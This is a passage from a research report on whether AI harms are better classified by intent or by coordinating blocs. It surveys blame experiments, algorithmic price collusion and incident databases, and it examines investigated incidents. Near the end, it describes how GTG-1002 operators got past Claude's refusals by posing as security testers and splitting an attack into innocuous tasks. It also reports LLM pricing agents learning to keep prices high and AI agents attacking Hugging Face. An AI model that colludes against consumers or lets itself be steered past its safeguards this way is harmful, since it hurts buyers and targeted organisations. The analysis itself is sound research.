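| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

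Jenny acts alone in every version, so classifying the versions by bloc would leave out everything that affected the ratings. Belief also mattered more than desire, which suggests that people would judge the executives harshly for gambling on the ageing line, even though the executives hoped it would hold. But the exact percentages depend on the stories, and the outcome might have mattered more if Jenny's partner had sometimes died.

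In another experiment, Cushman changed the versions where nobody gets hurt. The partner lets go of Jenny's piece but picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns her hand on that. People blamed Jenny less for trying and failing to burn her partner when this happened than when the partner escaped unhurt. Cushman explains this by proposing that we judge in two ways at once. In one, we start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, we start from the action and examine the person's state of mind. When something else causes the harm, the first way of judging leads us to clear Jenny, even though her intent was just as bad. A company that tried and failed to black out a region might likewise be blamed less if a rival's carelessness blacked it out that evening.

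Cushman's volunteers saw only one version of each story, which may exaggerate the importance of the outcome. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* describes a study that asked participants to compare a lucky and an unlucky person. 71 per cent completely agreed that the two deserved the same blame, and 59 per cent that they deserved the same punishment. The harm was only to plants, so people might judge the two less equally if someone had died. According to *Moral luck in investment contexts*, earlier work by Kneer and Machery traced the effect of outcomes mainly to hindsight, which makes a harm seem more predictable once it has happened. Investigators nearly always know the outcome, so they are likely to overestimate what a company could have foreseen.

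### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman approves a plan that will raise profits and harm the environment, and says that he cares only about the profits. Of those who read this story, 82 per cent thought he had harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, the plan helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent. Of those who read that version, 77 per cent said he had not helped it intentionally.

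Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference. 90.5 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and only 7.5 per cent said he helped it intentionally. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two more successful ones, one of which found a gap of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. The effect may not be universal, though, since a study published in Persian, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, used more varied stories with an Iranian sample and did not find it.

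Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral. Others think people attribute further attitudes to the chairman. The second view fits what *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) calls "backwards inference", where people use an outcome to guess what somebody had in mind.

Under the definition of intent used here, the chairman foresaw the harm but did not intend it. Ordinary usage seems to fit the broader sense that Krueger raised when he asked whether "intend" covers the known results of an action. So witnesses or the public may say that a company caused a blackout "intentionally" whether its executives wanted the blackout or only knew it would happen. It is safer to ask separately what the executives wanted and what they knew.

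### Blame inside a group

People judge a board's intent much as they judge a chairman's. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, gave 65 people Knobe's story with a board in the chairman's place. Of those who read the harmful version, 97 per cent judged the board to have harmed the environment intentionally. They then told 102 other people that every member of the board had personally opposed the plan and tried to stop it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders had prevailed. Even so, 76 per cent of those who read the harmful version said the board had caused the harm intentionally.

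This result is striking coming from Szigeti, who has argued elsewhere that analysing the individuals accounts for all of the responsibility. He and Michael accept that the public may be wrong. The story also doesn't explain how a board can do what all its members tried to prevent, and some readers may have doubted that the members tried very hard. Still, the result suggests that people give different answers when asked whether a group intended a harm and whether anyone in it did.

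Acting in a group also seems to reduce the punishment people would give each member. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans stories in which someone acts either alone or with two others. In one story, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it and asks her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, Stacey, Anita and James do this together. The researchers also varied whether the characters meant any harm and whether anyone died.

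When the killing was intentional, the odds of a harsher punishment rating were about 1.8 times as high for a lone killer as for a member of a group. For accidental deaths they were about 1.5 times as high, and for failed attempts there was almost no difference. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the death, so being in a group doesn't reduce punishment when nobody dies. But when nobody meant any harm and none occurred, participants punished members of a group more than people who acted alone, which doesn't fit this explanation.

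This design nearly makes the comparison needed here, because it varies separately whether people acted together and whether they meant harm. But it also changes the number of people. Participants may have been lenient because Stacey coordinated with her friends, or just because there were two more people to blame. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* cites earlier findings that people hold a group more responsible when they see it as unified than when they see it as a collection of separate individuals. Coordination might therefore increase the blame on a group while being one of several people reduces the blame on each member.

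No published experiment appears to vary both coordination and intent while keeping the number of people fixed. Such an experiment would not be hard to run using the three power companies that each switch off one line. Their executives would speak by telephone in half of the stories and have no contact in the other half. Within each half, the executives would want a blackout in some versions, know of the danger and ignore it in others, and be unaware of it in the rest. Until somebody does this, the view that people care more about states of mind than about coordination depends on comparing studies that use different stories and scales.

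People also distinguish between members of a group by their roles. In an experiment from *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), one company made the decisions about a faulty oil rig and another carried them out by installing it. After a disastrous spill, participants held the company that made the decisions more responsible.

### Sharing blame with an AI system

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each of about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

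| What happened | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sought power and chose to hack for money | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moves from the user to the AI when the user no longer orders the crime, even though the same user and AI take part each time. Participants didn't treat the AI quite like a person, however. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human's blame was about 94, which is 20 points more than the AI received for the same choice.

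A later experiment split the AI system into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate samples, so part of the drop may have another cause. The result is still a problem for classification by headcount, because a company's lawyers could describe one system as two and perhaps reduce the blame on a human.

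Carro and Lagnado also added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user is a criminal, and the developer discovers in testing that the system can attack banks but releases it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the user is harmless, and the developer skips the security tests. Participants judged the developer about equally in both. They may see little difference between recklessness and negligence, or the criminal user may have drawn blame away from the reckless developer and hidden a difference.

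Juries can't assign a share of legal fault to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who gets the blame instead. They asked 199 Americans to divide fault for unintentional harms, such as the loss of a business's data, among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

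One participant first gave 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company had taken over its system's share, it would have had 55 per cent. Instead, the participant reduced the company's share to 30 and gave 25 to the victim and 45 to the user. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed an AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Many of these participants may have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would explain. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI, and this experiment suggests that some of the blame could then fall on the person who was hurt.

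Only a third of these participants gave the AI any fault, but Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed it heavily. This may be because Nguyen and colleagues first taught their participants a legal test of fault and made the shares of fault add up to 100 per cent, whereas Carro and Lagnado let people blame everyone as much as they liked.

Short stories like these are a poor guide to how people would judge a very large harm. Participants learn exactly what each character knew and wanted, whereas investigators of a real disaster have to infer this from messages and testimony. Participants also read for a few minutes and answer alone, while a jury may hear evidence for weeks and then debate it. The harms in the stories are small, usually a burned hand, a single death or some stolen money. A participant who rates the punishment for one murder at seven out of seven cannot give a higher rating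 to someone who kills thousands.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Imagine two shops that sell the same product and each choose a high or a low price every morning. If both choose the high price, each earns $10 that day. If both choose the low price, each earns $6. If they choose differently, the cheaper shop earns $14 and the other earns $2. On any single day a shop earns more with the low price, whatever the other shop does, so competition should push both prices down.

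The calculation changes if the shops react to each other. Suppose that whenever one of them cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next two days and then return to the high price. A shop that cuts gains $4 today and loses $4 on each of those two days. If it values a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today, the loss is worth 4 × (0.9 + 0.81), or $6.84, which is more than the $4 it gains, so cutting doesn't pay.

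A program can discover this without anyone explaining it. Q-learning is an old and fairly simple kind of machine learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge in each situation. Here a situation is the prices that both shops charged over the last two days. Every morning the program goes through the same steps:

1. It finds the current situation in its table and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes, especially early on, it tries a random price instead.
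2. It observes its profit and the new situation.
3. It adjusts its estimate for the price it tried, using the formula below.

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the value of a dollar tomorrow, which is 0.9 here.

Suppose both shops have been charging the high price. Continuing to do so for ever is worth $100, but the program wrongly estimates that a price cut is worth $110. It tries one, earns $14 and finds itself at the start of a price war. If it values that situation correctly, at 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 100 = $92.40, and α is 0.1, its new estimate for cutting is

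0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.9 × 92.40) = $108.72.

More attempts would pull the estimate down towards $97.16. Once it falls below $100, the program normally keeps its price high.

This example assumes that the other shop already punishes price cuts. But both programs start by trying prices more or less at random, and nothing guarantees that they will learn to punish. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that such programs can learn to. Their Q-learning programs competed in a simulated market, could not communicate, and had profit as their only goal. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

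The forced cut matters because high prices alone could mean the programs had failed to learn how to compete. Economists still argue about this. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm's inner workings in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), these weaknesses led researchers to ask whether language models, which don't share them, would also keep prices high. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this with GPT-4, a model from 2023.

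In each round, every model read its instructions, the recent results and notes it had left for itself, then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how much more. Their written reasoning suggested that they were partly trying to avoid a price war. Language models have presumably read about price wars in training, so they can know that a price war would lose them money without starting one.

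GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer studies use more realistic markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier experiments usually gave every seller the same or nearly the same agent. It treats collusion as fragile and examines what happens when the agents differ, for instance in how far ahead they are instructed to plan. The agents see their own prices, sales and profits but not the underlying demand.

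The two shops show why patience matters. If one of them values a dollar tomorrow at only 50 cents, a two-day price war costs it 4 × (0.5 + 0.25), or $3. It gains $4 by cutting its price, so it cuts, and one impatient seller is enough to end the high prices for both. Real companies may well give their agents different goals and different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) is about such mixed markets. Developers can already build merchant agents with Claude from a published blueprint, cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). It is still unknown how often today's models would keep prices high in real markets.

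Two copies of one model that receive the same information may also choose the same high price without reacting to each other. To find out whether they are coordinating, a researcher can force one of them to cut its price, as Calvano et al. did, and see whether the other responds.

### Coordination as evidence of intent

Two programs that punish price cuts and then return to a high price form a coordination bloc, but their owners needn't belong to it. The owners may never have spoken to each other, and they may not know what their programs have learned.

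This makes coordination weaker evidence of what people intended. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the managers of two companies have agreed to keep prices high. She expects coordinated prices 90 per cent of the time if they have agreed, and 10 per cent of the time if they set prices themselves without agreeing. Seeing coordinated prices should raise her suspicion to 50 per cent. If the companies instead use pricing programs that coordinate on their own half the time, the same prices should raise it only to about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but the evidence must weaken as coordination without human involvement becomes more common.

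It is less clear how far this applies to disasters. The programs in these markets set prices repeatedly, lose little profit from each mistake, and can punish a rival the next day. A large blackout or the release of a dangerous AI system may happen only once, which leaves no time to learn from punishment. Pricing experiments therefore can't show that AI systems would learn to coordinate to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Agents that can exchange messages may need less repetition, and OpenAI's agents coordinated outside any simulated market when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

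The lack of an agreement doesn't clear the owners either. One may have bought her pricing program expecting it to stop undercutting her rivals, and another may have noticed after a month that prices never fell and left the program running. An investigator would have to find out what each owner expected when she turned the program on and what she had seen when she decided to keep it.

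## What incident databases record about intent and responsibility

A classification that leaves out intent loses much only if people can reliably tell intended harms from unintended ones. An investigator who can read a company's messages often can. Someone sorting thousands of incidents usually has only a few news articles about each, so it matters how well people, or language models, agree about intent when using such records.

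### Intent in lists of risks

One large attempt to code intent uses published warnings instead of incidents. For the 2026 version of *The AI risk repository*, researchers at MIT and elsewhere collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Their causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
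- Timing: does it occur before or after the system's deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "other", mainly for risks whose description doesn't specify an answer or fits both. The researchers started from Yampolskiy's pathways and revised them in three rounds. Yampolskiy's scheme treats "on purpose" and "independently" as alternative answers to one question, so it can't classify an AI system as becoming dangerous both by itself and on purpose. Asking about entity and intent separately makes that classification possible.

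The researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks. They coded 35 per cent as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and about 30 per cent as "other". The repository counts a risk each time a framework mentions it, so ten frameworks that warn about deepfakes produce ten entries, while a harm that happens every day has one entry if only one framework mentions it. The figures therefore don't measure how much of the harm from AI is intentional, but they do show that people who write about AI risk often describe a danger without saying whether anyone would intend it.

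"Intentional" here also covers more than what a person aims at or chooses as a means. By this test, all one hundred deaths in Wilma's bombing were intentional, although she wanted only two of them. "Unintentional" is broad too, and would cover the blackouts caused by a gamble, by neglect and by bad luck.

These counts are weak evidence that anyone can code intent reliably. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the researchers haven't formally tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

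### How well coders agree

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by coding real incidents. It pools three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and an OECD monitor that clusters news reports. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, about two thirds of them found only in the OECD monitor.

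A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded every incident from its record and linked articles, and had to support each label with a quotation. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the larger model's labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and found agreement of 0.92 (kappa) across the labels.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Let p₀ be the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Then

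κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 incidents, each calls 40 of them deliberate, and they agree on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52 per cent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.79. Now suppose each coder calls only five incidents deliberate and they again agree on 90. By chance they would agree on 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. In this second case, the coders disagree on every incident that either of them called deliberate.

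The two models agreed better on some labels than on others. The ranges cover three runs.

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |

The type of risk partly depends on intent, though none of these labels has that name. The codebook's first rule for close calls is to ask who drove the harm. An incident belongs under "Malicious actors and misuse" if a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, and under misinformation or system safety if the system failed or misbehaved without such deliberate use. Two coders who disagreed about whether a harm was deliberate would usually choose different types of risk, so a kappa near 0.9 suggests that they seldom disagreed about intent.

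That is fairly good evidence that coders can recognise deliberate harm in press reports, but the same company makes both models, so they may share mistakes, and the human check combines all the labels in one figure. Coders can also agree because a rule is easy to apply, even if the rule is wrong.

An imperfect intent label can still be useful. Suppose coders recorded intent wrongly one time in ten, for intentional and unintentional cases alike. In the 100 invented cases used earlier, their label would reduce the uncertainty about intent from 0.904 bits to about 0.434, or by 52 per cent, whereas a bloc label that was never wrong reduced it by only a fifth. Coders would have to be wrong about intent nearly one time in four for their label to be as uninformative as a perfect bloc label. The objection that intent is too hard to code would therefore hold only if coders agreed much less often than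 Allmendinger and colleagues found.

### Misuse without a known misuser

Allmendinger and colleagues place 3,828 incidents, or 43 per cent, under "Malicious actors and misuse". This figure leaves out some deliberate harm. For example, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them other people's Instagram accounts, but the coders filed the incident under security vulnerabilities, which the paper groups with system failures.

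A separate question in the codebook would identify such cases. It asks whether the harm came from using the system for its intended purpose or from misusing it and, if it was misused, whether by the deployer, a user or a third party. The question's terms come from the EU's AI Act, so misuse here needn't be malicious. The paper doesn't report how many incidents received each answer or how well the coders agreed.

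Like the older division into misuse and accidents, this question would separate the ordered blackout from the other three, but nothing in the codebook would distinguish those three from each other. The codebook also bars coders from judging whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. This is sensible for a coder working from three news articles, but foreseeability is a large part of what makes a company negligent.

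Judging by the table, responsibility is harder to code than deliberate harm. The models had their lowest kappa, 0.66, on identifying the deployer. Definitions of a deployer also differ between databases. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers in the Meta case as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues did not use its labels. They follow the AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, so they count Meta as both provider and deployer of the chatbot and the hackers as neither.

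The choice of definition affects whom a reader would hold responsible. If Meta and the hackers are both deployers, a count of incidents by deployer records the incident against both in the same way, although Meta at worst left a weakness that the hackers exploited. Someone looking for blocs might also see both names in one field and assume they were working together, when the hackers were attacking Meta. The AI Act's definition avoids this, but it removes the people with the worst intentions from the list of actors, so they appear only as an unnamed "third party" in the question about misuse.

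For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of misuse, the record lists no provider or deployer of the system. A fake video of a celebrity promoting a worthless investment is plainly deliberate, even if no journalist finds out who made it or with which software. Such cases are hard to classify by bloc, because a coder can be confident that somebody intended the harm without knowing whether it was one person, a gang or several gangs using the same trick.

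These gaps can greatly change the apparent amount of misuse. The main analysis by Allmendinger and colleagues covers only the 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Misuse makes up 8 per cent of these incidents, compared with 43 per cent of the larger set. A researcher who studied only incidents involving an identifiable large company would conclude that deliberate harm is rare.

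### No field for acting together

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main schemes for defining, classifying and reporting incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, including MIT's, which has a field for intent, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues don't think this variety is necessarily bad, since one taxonomy may describe why an incident happened and another what harm it did. They are more worried about conflicting definitions of an incident, because a definition can determine what a company must legally report.

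None of the schemes that they or Allmendinger and colleagues describe has a field for whether the people or systems behind a harm could act together. A few come close:

- The OECD's reporting framework asks whether an incident involved several interacting AI systems, and separately about intentional misuse. Systems can interact without coordinating, as when one overloads a line that another depends on.
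- The MIT taxonomy of harms has a category for multi-agent risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it covers both conflict and collusion between agents, so it puts agents that fight each other together with agents that conspire. Only 7 per cent of the 74 frameworks mention such risks.
- The codebook for the 9,001 incidents mentions coordination in a rule about fabricated political media. If a campaign, a network, a state or a named political group made or spread a fake, it counts as disinformation. A single fake with no identified actor counts as false information, a category otherwise meant for content that nobody intended as a deception.

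Under the last rule, coders classify a harm as deliberate only if the article identifies a group. Someone who forges a recording of a candidate and posts it anonymously surely means to deceive voters, but coders would group the incident with chatbots' factual errors. The rule may even raise kappa, because coders can easily check for a group. It is also a small, real example of the loss this report describes, because coders who find no organised actor record that nobody intended the harm.

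Nobody appears to have tested the bloc classification on these records. A first test would take little work. Two coders could read the same few hundred incidents and judge whether the people and systems that produced each harm could have agreed on a common course of action and carried it out. The coders would probably agree about a single company with its own software, but they might agree much less about scammers who use the same tools, or about several companies' agents, since news articles rarely describe how such groups communicate and decide. Even an investigator with access to the systems may struggle, because Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not record enough to reconstruct what happened. Until someone runs the test, the difficulty of coding intent is not a fair reason to prefer blocs.

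### What the press doesn't report

Incident databases depend heavily on journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that this overrepresents large, English-speaking companies and misses unreported incidents. The reliance on journalists probably also favours harms with a clear culprit, because a deepfake fraud makes a better story than a slow decline in the quality of a service.

Recklessness is easy to miss because most reckless acts cause no harm. If ten companies each run a power line with a one in ten chance of failing, the expected number of blackouts is one. The other nine or so companies behaved just as badly but will probably never appear in a database. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm, and the combined corpus leaves out events that didn't cause any. Aviation and other dangerous industries have systems for collecting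 near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Even when a gamble fails, the first news articles rarely reveal what managers knew. An engineer's warning may come out in court two years later. The codebook treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, so a record could improve as they proceed if somebody updates it. It also counts a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported, so some of the incidents may not have happened as described.

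Incident databases record structural harm least well, because an entry needs an event with a date and a victim, and harm that arises from everyone's incentives may have neither. A register of railway incidents kept in 1913 would have listed collisions and derailments, but not the mobilisation timetables that may have contributed to war the next year.

Some such harms are recorded. The nearest label in the corpus covers harms that first arise in the wider systems around an AI, such as labour markets, institutions or the environment, including harms that exist only in aggregate. Of the 1,901 incidents involving companies with securities filings, at least 315, or about one in six, received this label. This doesn't show how common structural harm is, because the corpus contains only what somebody noticed and wrote up as an incident. The rules for grouping reports also make patterns harder to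 see, because they separate the same harm by different actors. If a dozen developers each skip their safety tests to keep up with the rest, and each releases a chatbot that hurts someone, the corpus will list a dozen separate incidents, and the race may not appear in any of them.

Companies' own disclosures don't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings around the time of an incident had mentioned that type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of what the paper calls social system harms, which covers damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power. Some of these are deliberate, so the category isn't the same as structural harm, but the explanation they favour would apply to both. Someone injured by an AI system can sue the company, which gives it a financial reason to mention the risk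 to investors, but hardly anyone has a claim when the harm is spread thinly over a whole society.

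## Four investigated incidents sorted both ways

Investigators with time and legal powers can learn much that early news reports miss. A safety board can read a test car's logs, and a prosecutor can obtain a trader's emails. Official investigators spent years on the first two incidents below. Almost everything known about the third comes from the company whose AI the attackers used. The fourth happened in July 2026, and the official inquiries into it are at an early stage.

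### The flash crash and Navinder Sarao

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. A few shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Critch and Russell give the crash as a real example of their type 1, diffusion of responsibility, because the interaction of trading programs from many companies caused it.

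The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. They traced the fall to a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed. To protect itself against falling share prices, the company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume that everyone had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In the regulators' account, the crash then developed as follows:

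1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts.
2. They didn't want to hold them for long, so they began selling them to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. If volume goes from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that sells 9 per cent of it goes from 900 to 4,500, even if no new buyers have appeared.
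4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The traders weren't a bloc because they had no way to agree on a common course of action. Nothing in the regulators' report suggests that any of them wanted a crash.

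Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded the same contracts from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash he had used a program to place up to $200 million of sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell. According to the CFTC, his orders made up at least a fifth of the exchange's sell orders for that contract. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. He agreed to give up almost $12.9 million in profits and pay a civil penalty of about twice that. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had already spent in jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency, partly because he had helped them.

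Regulators and academics disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The CFTC argued that his orders added to a severe imbalance between sellers and buyers, one of the conditions that led to the crash. But its joint report with the SEC hadn't mentioned him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the exchange's order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017). They concluded that the fund company's sale was enough to cause the crash, given the state of the market that day. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it.

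The timing supports them. By the CFTC's own account, Sarao cancelled the last of these orders at about 2.40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He also spoofed on many other days when the market didn't crash. He may still have contributed, since hours of false orders may have scared off buyers who were needed a few minutes later, but he was probably a minor cause at most. His guilty plea doesn't settle the question, because neither crime requires proof that he caused a crash.

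Sarao's culpability depends on which harm we ask about. He deceived other traders on purpose. He made about $879,000 on the day of the crash, but there is no sign that he wanted it to happen, so he was at most reckless about it. If Aldrich and his co-authors are right that he couldn't have foreseen the crash, he wasn't even negligent. The fund company chose a program that ignored the price, which looks careless in hindsight, but regulators brought no case against it.

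Prosecutors tried to show that Sarao had later been part of a small bloc. After the crash he had paid a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, to write trading software, and they charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with helping Sarao spoof. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury couldn't agree on the rest, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. The two men had plainly worked together on the software, but that wasn't enough to show that they had agreed to commit a crime with it.

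In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A more refined system later replaced these pauses. In July 2010, Congress made spoofing an explicit offence. Such pauses can limit a crash whoever starts it, even a fund company with an honest reason to sell.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

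The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake unnecessarily. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

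The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that system working, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The safety board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising test drivers poorly and failing to guard against their growing inattentive, and it blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown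 drivers using their phones. The board added that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona had supervised the tests too little.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case because another office had a possible conflict of interest, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her short letter gave no legal reasoning. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is the lesser crime in Arizona because prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant caused a death, but it requires recklessness, whereas negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within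 two weeks of the crash.

The safety board and the prosecutors don't necessarily contradict each other. The board wanted to know how to prevent another crash, and identifying a bad safety culture can help greatly with that. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime. The engineers who delayed the braking could say that they relied on the driver, while Vasquez could say that Uber had put her alone in a dull job that invites inattention. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, and only Vasquez, the person closest to the harm, was convicted.

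One email suggests that some people at Uber may have been worse than negligent. Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, sent it to executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn them about safety. He wrote that a test car had suffered damage nearly every other day in February. His readers were reckless if they understood that this meant a serious danger to the public and carried on without a good reason, but negligence seems more accurate if they never made that connection. Knowing that Miller and his readers were in the same bloc doesn't help much, because he was trying to stop what they were allowing.

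The crash also illustrates the structural view of risk, since Uber was far behind its main rival. The *New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling to get its cars to average 13 miles between driver interventions, while Waymo claimed nearly 5,600 miles in its California tests. This pressure may help explain why Uber took so many chances. But the safety board's statement of the cause doesn't mention competition, and the crash doesn't meet the strict definition of structural harm, because one company could probably have prevented it by leaving a braking system switched on.

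Uber stopped its self-driving tests on public roads for nine months. When it resumed them, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency brake on and removed the one-second delay. In late 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

### The espionage campaign of GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and its first targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

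People chose the targets, and groups of Claude agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators returned at a few points to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, Claude works for one to four hours, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

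Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless.

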